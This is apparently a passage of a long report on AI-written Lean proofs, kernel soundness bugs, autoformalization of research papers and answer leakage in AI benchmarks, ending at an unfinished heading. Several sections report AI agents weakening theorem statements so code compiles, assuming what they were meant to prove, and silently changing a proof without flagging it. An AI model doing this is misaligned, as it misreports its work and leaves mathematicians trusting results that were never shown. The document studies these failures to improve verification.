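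People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier, such as covering only n = 4, is more dangerous. Some of Lean's conventions make such mistakes more likely. For example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. Someone might write a − b = 0 to mean that a and b are equal, but in Lean it means only that a is no larger than b.

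Reading the statement takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. The definitions include all the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fall outside the infinite families, and most of these groups are still missing from Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

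Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is correctly stated. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition on the list described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a proof would still be possible if the list had extra entries, or if the definition of a simple group were too narrow.

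### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs, and more would follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a caution from the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

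Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean's reliability, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error was likely to be in one of those anyway. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the formalised results, since it would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

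The published counts of formalised results differ. Actu Alt Plus reported in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) on 8 October that 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22 per cent) had been verified in Lean. Two days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) said in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Buzzard wrote in a November post that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code.

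The first figure probably counts problems instead of manuscripts, because OpenAI grouped related manuscripts into families and Fortnow's catalogue marks whole families as formalised. If so, 162 of the 372 problems is 44 per cent, close to the other two figures. The remaining differences could come from whether a count includes any Lean code or only complete proofs, and from OpenAI adding more code after the release. Buzzard also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. That would be 78 per cent of the problems but only 40 per cent of the manuscripts, so it is probably closer to a count of manuscripts.

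Around 38 of these 290, or 13 per cent, have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Some of the code proves only intermediate results, and Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published the collection before finishing every formalisation.

Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The conjecture is about multiplicity, a whole number that describes how irregular a shape is at a point. A curve has multiplicity 1 where it is smooth and 2 at a point where it crosses itself once. Algebraists describe the shape near a point with a kind of number system called a local ring. Lech's conjecture says, roughly, that if one local ring sits inside another in a suitably regular way, the smaller ring's multiplicity can't exceed the larger one's. The proof in paper 194 has no restriction on the dimension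 or type of ring.

The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but it isn't the full conjecture. If the code passes the other three checks, it establishes Corollary 5.4. The full conjecture still depends on the written proof, which could contain an error in the parts Lean did not check. A reader who knows only that the paper came with Lean code could easily miss this. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, believes that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis also leaves out the main theorem.

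By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked whether the other 252 or so formalisations state the right theorem. Buzzard knew of no reason to expect failures, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". AI translation of mathematics into Lean also sometimes changes the meaning of a statement.

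Some of the statements are easy to check. One of OpenAI's most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result in November, but the example still shows how much a trusted library reduces the work of checking a statement. By contrast, a reader of the classification theorem must examine thousands of lines of new definitions.

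### Does the code run, and does it prove the theorem?

Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process every file and check every proof. For a small project this takes one command, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he made no claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling a Lean project can run any program its author has included, even one that deletes files.

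A project that compiles may still contain `sorry` or an extra axiom. Code can also change how Lean interprets a statement, so that the theorem Lean checks isn't exactly the one the reader sees. The Lean Language Reference therefore treats any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. This is a precaution and doesn't imply that the AI meant to deceive anyone.

For such proofs, the manual recommends a program described in Lean's *Comparator*. Someone the reader trusts first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. The program compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. It then checks that the proof is of the same statement and uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. A person still has to check that the statement in the trusted file is the intended one.

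Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit in which an AI model applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 Lean files on a website it had written. Six kernels accepted all of the files in their final form. However, two of the original files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and thirteen of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved. The audit was small and the model was checking its own work, so the numbers may not be typical, but it shows that a proof can pass every automatic check while the English description beside it is wrong.

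### A bug in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of recursive definition. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. No bug in a proof assistant is more serious, because every statement follows from a contradiction. On 28 July, three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later and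 soon released corrected versions of Lean.

The error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered it by accident, because an earlier stage of the program catches the faulty expression. It therefore mainly threatened people checking code from untrusted sources.

Independent checkers exist to catch such bugs. Because Lean produces proof objects, a separately written program can check them without Lean's kernel. A false proof then passes both checks only if each program has its own bug that lets it through. The main independent checker, nanoda, is written in a different programming language, Rust. A week-old version of it also accepted the Collatz proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.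 Independent checkers therefore help most when they are up to date and have as little in common as possible.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an unsound proof that the main kernel had accepted. Isabelle doesn't need to store proof objects, which can take up a lot of memory. Paulson compares relying on proof objects to towing a spare car that doesn't start when the first one breaks down.

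De Moura reported evidence to the contrary two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more errors in Lean's kernel. The model found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can catch errors that the first misses. It doesn't contradict Paulson's observation, because the errors came from a deliberate search and not from proofs offered as genuine.

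The developers have since added a command that rechecks a whole project with four additional kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The third, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The fourth, con-ron, is a Rust version of con-leche that guards against errors in the compiler con-leche relies on.

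The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This is less circular than it may seem, because a faulty con-leche could pass only if the official kernel had a bug that affected this particular proof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. However, the current way of exporting proofs to external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, and one repository already has more than 50 million lines.

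In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. If a proof has passed several current kernels, a misunderstanding of its statement is much more likely than a bug that affects them all.

### Should mathematicians formalise everything?

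Formalisation used to be too slow for most research. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, says that translating the proof took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI agents produced the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 8 September, Jared Lichtman announced the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

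There are good reasons to build a formal library quickly. Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability, and a formal library would let people build on a theorem without wondering whether its proof has a gap. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. AI systems could also check their work as they go and abandon wrong lines of reasoning early, but they can do this in current research only if a library already contains the definitions and theorems they need.

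Computer checking is most urgently needed when an AI system produces a proof that people can't follow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that certain solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, blow up in finite time (their values become infinite). Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but say there is little doubt the result is correct, because it came with a Lean proof. Human referees might have needed years to reach the same confidence.

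Avigad and colleagues also want nearly all of mathematics to have a formal version, and they expect AI to do much of the work, but they object to doing it as fast as possible. They argue that a formal proof of a well-established theorem is valuable mainly if people can use it to do more mathematics. In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. formalised Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing, which a group of mathematicians was already formalising. The group tried to clean up the AI-generated code for the eight-dimensional case, then found it easier to throw it away and write a better version, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

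They also fear that a hasty project could do lasting damage by spending millions of dollars on a library nobody uses, discouraging researchers from doing the work properly and making it difficult to start again. They say a "lousy formalization of existing results" is worse than none.

That seems too strong for code that people treat as disposable. If AI can produce a formal proof in days, a bad one is easy to replace, as the sphere-packing group's experience suggests. A clumsy proof may also be good enough when people only want to know whether a new theorem is true.

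The warning is much more convincing for definitions. People can rely on a theorem without reading its proof once a kernel has accepted it, but a faulty definition affects every later statement that uses it. Experts have to read definitions one by one, and an AI-generated library can grow far faster than they can review it. Tau Ceti, which contains the unreviewed definitions of the sporadic groups, had passed three million lines by October and was larger than Mathlib.

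## Can a program translate a whole paper into checkable mathematics?

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into the language of a proof assistant. Several systems now do this for whole research papers, or at least for their main theorems, and the Lean code they produce usually compiles without gaps. But some of the formal statements differ in meaning from the paper's, and it still takes an expert to find them. The translation process also reveals mistakes in the papers.

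### From a PDF to a Lean project

A paper is harder to translate than a single theorem because its parts depend on each other. An assumption in section 2 may apply to a theorem in section 5 that doesn't repeat it, and a definition has to mean the same thing in every file that uses it. The paper may also rely on background theory that Mathlib lacks. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with these problems in stages.

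The system first converts the PDF into text, and an agent lists every definition, assumption, algorithm, lemma and theorem. The agent attaches section-wide assumptions to each result they cover and adds an entry for anything the paper uses without defining it. It then builds a dependency graph linking each item to those it relies on. For example, in a 2009 paper on the FISTA optimization algorithm, the theorem about the algorithm's speed depends on two definitions and four lemmas. The graph can't contain loops, so the system can start with the basic definitions and work towards the main theorems.

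Next, one agent writes each statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A second agent compares the statement with the paper's text, and a third repairs any mismatch. They repeat this until the second agent accepts the statement, and the system then freezes it.

To fill in a proof, one agent reads the paper's argument and plans the steps, another states helper lemmas, and a third writes the Lean code. If the code fails, the system sends the errors back to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner may conclude that the statement lacks an assumption, and the system can then unfreeze the statement to add one. Finally, the system shortens the proofs, compiles all the files together and checks that no placeholder remains.

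Bai and colleagues also gave the system a supporting library of 48,000 lines, based partly on a textbook, because Mathlib covers only part of the theory that optimization papers use.

### Statements that change their meaning

Bai and colleagues ran the system on 20 optimization papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The shortest was a five-page paper from 1983 and the longest had 43 pages. All 20 projects compiled without placeholders. Four experts, two per paper, compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7 per cent) faithful. The team's per-paper counts add up to 497 items, so the rate may be closer to 95.2 per cent. Thirteen papers had no unfaithful statements, but in one paper the experts rejected 6 of 24.

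One unfaithful statement came from a remark in a 2015 paper that the path of a certain system converges strongly to a point if the setting has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean version assumes the Kadec–Klee property and concludes the same property, without mentioning the path. Its proof is `id`, the function that returns its input. The checking agent still accepted the statement. The remark's wording probably contributed to the error, because it begins "By a similar argument" and leaves the reader to work out which path it means.

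Another came from a theorem about a moving point slowed by friction. The paper proves that the point's speed never increases and eventually falls faster than 1/t, where t is time. The Lean version adds several assumptions, including that the velocity tends to zero. The paper derives this in its proof, so the Lean theorem assumes part of what it should prove.

A Lean version of a theorem can legitimately add some assumptions that the printed statement lacks. The proof of a 2003 theorem uses a condition "by hypothesis", although the theorem never lists it. The experts accepted a Lean version that adds the condition, since the original authors clearly meant to include it. "Faithful" therefore means that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, judged from the whole paper. Bai and colleagues didn't show that the condition follows from the listed assumptions, so the theorem could still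 be false as printed.

Agents also weaken statements to get their code to compile. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, saw this even though they had told the agents that "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". One derivation needed Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables, but OpenAI's Codex agent proved only the one-variable version. After a reminder, it stated the full theorem and left the proof open. Aristotle, a specialised theorem-proving system, then proved it in about 12 minutes.

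Applied mathematics adds difficulties because a theorem may describe a program running on a real computer. Tekriwal and colleagues asked Claude Code to formalize a bound on the rounding error in a long sum. The pen-and-paper version assumes that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to store. Claude Code's first version used a model of arithmetic in which numbers have no size limit, and it assumed an inequality it was supposed to prove. Only the sixth version was right, after experts had supplied the exact algorithm and explained how to represent it. By contrast, Codex formalized a matrix identity in just over four minutes, with no corrections, when given precise definitions and a complete proof.

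### When the paper is wrong

A printed theorem may be false even if its meaning is undisputed. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that helps authors find and repair such errors in their own work. The system reviews each statement in ordinary language before translating the paper into Lean. Its creators tried it on three of their own papers, and in one, five of the seven results did not hold as printed.

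That paper is about the effect of a treatment when an unobserved shock is extreme. D is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else. Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is their outcome without it, so the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these two outcomes for each person. They also know some background characteristics, X, but not the shock, U.

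Proposition 3.3 gives a formula for the average effect, relative to the size of the shock, as the shock becomes very large. It assumes that treatment is unrelated to the two possible outcomes among people with the same X, and that the shock is unrelated to both X and treatment. These assumptions don't justify a step in the proof that uses treated people with a given shock to infer how treatment would have affected untreated people with the same shock.

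The system's reviewer showed this with a counterexample. Half of the people receive the treatment at random. The size of the shock, W, is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds w is w⁻³. Without treatment, everyone's outcome is 0. With treatment, the outcome is W for people in the treated group, but for people in the untreated group it would have been

T(W) = (1 − W⁻³)^(−1/3).

W⁻³ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − W⁻³. T(W) therefore has the same distribution as W, and if we ignore the shock, the two groups have the same range of possible outcomes. Both of the paper's assumptions hold. But T reverses the order, so it is large when the shock is small and close to 1 when it is large. For a shock of 10, T is about 1.0003.

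Now consider only shocks larger than some high threshold t. Their average size is 3t/2, so the treated group's average effect, divided by t, is 3/2. The formula takes this as the answer for everyone. In the untreated group, the effect would have been close to 1, and dividing by an ever larger t brings it to 0. Half of the people are in each group, so the true average is

½ × 3/2 + ½ × 0 = 3/4.

The repair keeps the formula and adds the missing assumption, that treatment is unrelated to the average possible outcomes among people with the same X and the same shock. It also adds technical conditions, such as a limit on how fast the outcome can grow, so that its average exists. After this and the other repairs, the system proved all seven results in Lean.

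The system found the counterexample in its ordinary-language review, before it wrote any Lean, so the case is also evidence that careful AI reviewing can find errors. Lean mainly confirmed that the repaired results follow from the assumptions now listed.

### What only the author can decide

There is usually more than one way to repair a false theorem. In the counterexample, the effect on people who received the treatment really is 3/2. An author who mainly cared about those people might have narrowed the claim to them instead of adding an assumption about everyone. Either repair could make the theorem valid, and a program can't tell from the mathematics which one suits the paper.

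Ambiguous wording raises the same problem. The system listed 94 places in this paper where it had to make a reading explicit. It could infer most of these from context, and the authors could correct any it got wrong. While writing the Lean statements, it found four more points that only the authors could settle. One was whether the lower bound on any group's probability of treatment may change with the sample size. Both readings make sense but give different theorems.

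Of the other two papers, one was about optimal transport, and the system proved all 12 of its results as printed. The other was about neural causal models, and 15 of its 29 results needed some revision. The system proved 20 and refuted two others that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. Three papers by the system's own creators are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

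### Other errors that formalization has exposed

In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used a system called Theo to formalize the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from the STOC conference. Like a referee, Theo checks what a paper proves and usually accepts the results the paper cites. It lists each accepted result as an extra axiom, so anyone can see what was assumed. For two of the STOC papers, Theo also proved the cited results, so it needed no extra axioms.

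In a third STOC paper, Theo found a counterexample to Lemma 2.6, which the proof of the main theorems relies on. The theorems may still be true, but Theo couldn't find another proof of the inequality the lemma was supposed to establish, so it added the inequality as an axiom. The code compiles without `sorry`, but it proves the theorems only if that inequality is true.

Physics papers can contain such errors too. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) checked a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the standard model of particle physics, chosen because an error seemed unlikely. The paper's main stability theorem gives a condition meant to ensure that the model's potential energy can't fall without limit. Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition, but the energy still does. The practical damage is probably small, because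 the error affects only cases on the boundary between stable and unstable.

Neither this project nor Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, relied on AI to write the Lean code. Tan used no language models and still found many errors and omissions in a published proof, all of which the final version fixes. Formalisation therefore helps largely because it requires every step to be explicit, whoever writes the code.

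Formalization can also catch errors that AI reviewers miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI reviews had passed a draft before GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days translating it into Lean. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in two of the arguments, and the model repaired them. A later comparison with the manuscript showed that the Lean version of the main theorem still relied on extra assumptions, which took more work to remove.

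A program that formalizes a proof may also correct it without flagging the change. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a draft proof by ChatGPT that the program Aristotle had formalized in Lean. The mathematicians later noticed that one step in the draft was wrong, even though the formal proof was complete. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked. A valid Lean proof therefore shows that the formal theorem is true, but not that the proof printed in the paper is correct.

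### Checking the translation

Expert review of every statement, as in Bai and colleagues' study, is hard to do on a large scale. For *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) formalized 20 papers on economics and computation in full and four in part, with almost a million lines of Lean code. Each paper has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements, so a person can check them without reading the proofs. People had checked few of these files by July 2026, and the project relied mainly on language models to judge the translations. Garg found minor bugs and unstated assumptions in the papers, but no fatal mistakes.

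The usual automatic check is back-translation. One model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses six model judges for this comparison and six more to look for trivial or contradictory statements. Each group of six is split evenly between two companies' models, and at least two of the three judges from each company must approve. This reduces the risk that a model misses its own mistakes, though different models can still make the same ones.

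To check definitions, Theo tries to prove familiar facts about each new one. For example, if a definition of prime numbers wrongly included 1, Theo could not prove that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes. But definitions remain difficult for AI agents. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), definitions were still the weakest part of an agent's code after an expert had reviewed it and asked for changes.

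Researchers can also test their own formalization by trying to use it to prove things they believe are false. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), researchers had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to refute one of the published results that their code assumed. Success would have suggested an error in the code.

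A translation can be tested more rigorously when a trusted Lean version of the statement already exists to compare it with. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains why proving that the two versions imply each other isn't enough. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are unrelated, but both are theorems in Mathlib, so a prover can show that each implies the other by proving both. A stronger prover makes the problem worse, because it can do this for more pairs of unrelated statements.

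SemantEq therefore restricts the steps in the proof. It allows logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations and equivalences from the library, changes of variables, and simple weakening, such as dropping one part of an "and" statement. These steps must be able to turn each statement into the other. The program reads the proof object that Lean checks to make sure the proof uses the other statement.

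Li and colleagues tested SemantEq on pairs of formal statements, some equivalent and some not. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that each statement in a pair implied the other. With two of the four prompts, it produced valid proofs for about two in five of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. SemantEq rejected all of them. With the best prompt, SemantEq accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81 per cent). It can therefore filter out wrong translations, but it also rejects some correct ones.

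The trusted statement also has to be correct, because SemantEq would accept a translation that copies its mistakes. Such mistakes occur even in benchmarks. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), another test of translations, withdrew one problem because its reference statement was wrong. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system that proved 22 benchmark statements false, most of which were false because they had been formalized incorrectly. One used `f 1/2` for the value of a function at one half, but Lean parses this as half of the function's value at 1.

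Strict automatic tests can make models look much worse at translation than they are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalTCS*, tested models on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The best model, Claude Opus 5, translated only 11.2 per cent of the statements successfully in eight attempts, compared with 95.7 per cent in Bai and colleagues' study. A translation counted as correct only if it passed BEq+, an older equivalence test that missed more than a third of the equivalent pairs in one of Li and colleagues' tests. BEq+ may miss even more when two correct translations define a paper's concepts differently. Bai and colleagues' system also had a library built for its field and could repair its statements repeatedly. The two scores are therefore compatible, and neither predicts how well a program would translate a paper from another field.

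### What it costs

Bai and colleagues' system used between 11 million and 275 million tokens per paper, about 2.2 billion in total, not counting those used to shorten proofs. Running Theo on the seven papers would have cost $13,681 at the standard price per token, with individual papers ranging from $438 to $4,527, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues actually paid about $1,200 for a six-month subscription. Garg's project had used tokens worth about $16,400 by early June, when 13 papers were finished and about five were in progress. That is roughly $900 per paper, including those in progress, though a subscription covered this too.

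These figures leave out the experts' time. They are also based on subscription prices, which are far lower than the standard price for the same number of tokens, so the work could become more expensive if companies change their terms.

### Which claims can a program translate?

Lean can check claims that follow logically from stated assumptions. These include most claims in mathematics and many in theoretical computer science, statistics, economic theory and theoretical physics. For example, Tooby-Smith's physics project takes the formula for the potential energy as given and uses Lean to check what follows from it.

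Some of these fields still lack the necessary libraries. Two of Garg's four unfinished papers needed results from computational complexity theory that were not yet available in Lean. Two of the finished papers rely heavily on continuous probability, and each took more than 100,000 lines of code.

A formal proof can't establish an empirical claim, because the claim depends on what happens in the world. For the 2021 alloy paper, Lean could confirm the calculation of the coherence length, but only by assuming the value of the magnetic field, and it could not confirm that the alloy superconducts.

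The repaired Proposition 3.3 has a similar limit. Lean has verified that the formula gives the right effect if treatment is unrelated to the average possible outcomes among people with the same characteristics and the same shock. Whether this assumption holds for a real group depends on how people came to be treated, and researchers can't check it directly because they never observe the shock.

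## How does leaked information raise the scores?

Leakage occurs when a program gets the answer to a test item by some route other than the reasoning the test is meant to measure. For example, a current model that "predicts" the 2021 alloy's 5.18 K may just be repeating a figure from its training data. Leaked answers raise a program's score on old claims but don't help with a new claim whose answer nobody has published.

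### Answers in the training data

Even if a test question isn't in the training data, a model may have learned the result from the paper behind the claim, or from a review, news report or later paper that repeats it.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out how much partial knowledge of an answer is worth. Backtesting means asking a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date, and a feasibility test with a knowledge cutoff is one form of it. In their model, leaked information pulls an honest forecast p towards the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

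leaky forecast = (1 − w)p + wo

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a fully remembered answer. The leak shrinks the squared error, which the Brier score averages, to (1 − w)² of what it would otherwise be. If a model without the leak would give a true claim a 40 per cent chance, its squared error would be 0.6² = 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1 (w = 0.5) raises it to 0.7 and cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

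Zhang and Stadie tested this on real questions by giving two copies of an open Qwen model extra training on news-style articles. The articles for one copy stated how events had turned out, and those for the other did not. One article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions but only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Leakage can therefore make a model look good at predicting surprising results, the kind it actually predicts worst.

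The effect can be much larger when the test items themselves are in the training data. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, an experiment that inserted benchmark documents into a model's original training data. One copy of a document raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40.

### Answers that a search can find

Jansen and colleagues measured how access to the answer affects scores on MATTER-OF-FACT. They compared the feasibility test, which limits searches by date, with a version that had no date limit and another that supplied the source paper. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

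| What the program could read | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results from earlier papers | 68 | 71 | 71 |
| Search results from any date | 76 | 90 | 87 |
| The source paper | 71 | 96 | 100 |

Removing the limit on the search added 19 points to o4-mini's score. The search could now return the source paper or later papers that cite it, so the program often had to read an answer instead of predicting one. Supplying the source paper added another 6 points, probably because the search had sometimes missed the passage that settles the claim. Claude gained 16 points from the first change and 13 from the second, though Jansen and colleagues gave it the source paper for only part of the test set. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the whole paper than with search results, so these differences also depend on how well a model reads.

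These differences show how much a failed date limit could inflate a score. If the limit failed for one claim in five, o4-mini's score would rise by about 4 points, which could be mistaken for progress. But the differences don't show how much leakage already inflates the score of 71, because a date limit restricts what the program can search, not what the model learned in training.

The limit is also fairly easy to enforce in a database of papers, which records when each one appeared. But a preprint posted before the cutoff may have been revised after it. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts papers by the date of their first version and warns that the text available at each cutoff needs a separate check.

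Ordinary web search is far less reliable, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions was opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81 and 55 per cent.

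Some pages had changed since they first appeared. A database of missile tests dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed old articles with newer sidebars. A 2016 article, for example, appeared beside a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A page can also leak an answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war.

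El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results and 0.242 with only clean pages, so clean pages hardly helped. With only pages that contained strong hints or the answer, the score improved to 0.108. That improvement overstates the effect of leaks in a typical backtest, because the team chose questions for which the search had returned the answer and then left out the clean pages. The team also used the same model to judge which pages leaked and to make the forecasts.

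A search engine can leak information even if every page is genuinely old, because it ranks pages by what people care about now. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A literature search that ranks papers by citations could have the same problem, since a paper may have most of its citations because a later experiment proved it right.

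### Answers in the wording or the choice of questions

False claims can also be recognisable by their style, for example if they are longer than the true ones or contain more negations or hedges. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, a 2024 paper, found that simple features of the text could predict the answers to some benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues found the same in yes-or-no forecasting questions that a program had generated from news articles. Even weak classifiers got over 80 per cent of them right.

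The usual test is a claim-only baseline, in which a program guesses the label without seeing the evidence, and SciFact passed it. The test is harder to apply to feasibility, where a program normally sees only the claim. The baseline then has to be too simple to know any science, such as a program that only counts words. Jansen and colleagues asked for neutral wording when a language model wrote their false claims, but they tested only full language models. The scores could therefore reflect knowledge of materials, recognition of how false claims are worded, or both. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measures length, negation and hedging in pairs of true and false answers, and also provides pairs rewritten to reverse such cues.

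The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a test given in 2025 includes a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A model can therefore infer from the test date that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10 per cent of the questions in one published forecasting set were trivial for this kind of reason.

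Researchers mostly publish the effects they find, so a model can raise its score by guessing that an effect exists. If a test asks whether an additive improved a battery, "yes" is a good guess, because researchers are less likely to publish a paper about a useless additive. A benchmark that balances true and false claims, such as MATTER-OF-FACT, removes this advantage.

### Training after the stated cutoff

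Companies publish a model's knowledge cutoff to tell users when its information may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the model has no later information. The date may cover only the main training on web text, and companies then train the model further on newer material, such as people's ratings of its answers. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, can also contain recent facts.

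Paleka and colleagues asked a GPT-4o model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that it knew of no meeting. When they first told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past the stated cutoff, but it isn't conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Using the model's release date is safer, since its weights (the numbers it learned in training) normally don't change afterwards.

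*SciPredict* uses only papers published after 31 March 2025, which it describes as "ensuring no data leakage". But *PreScience* (2026), another benchmark of scientific forecasting, lists reported cutoffs of the end of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and the end of August 2025 for GPT-5.2. *SciPredict* tested both models, so either could have trained on some of the source papers. Any leak probably didn't help much, because no model answered more than 26 per cent of the questions correctly, but it could still have affected the comparison with older models.

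### Tests that become public

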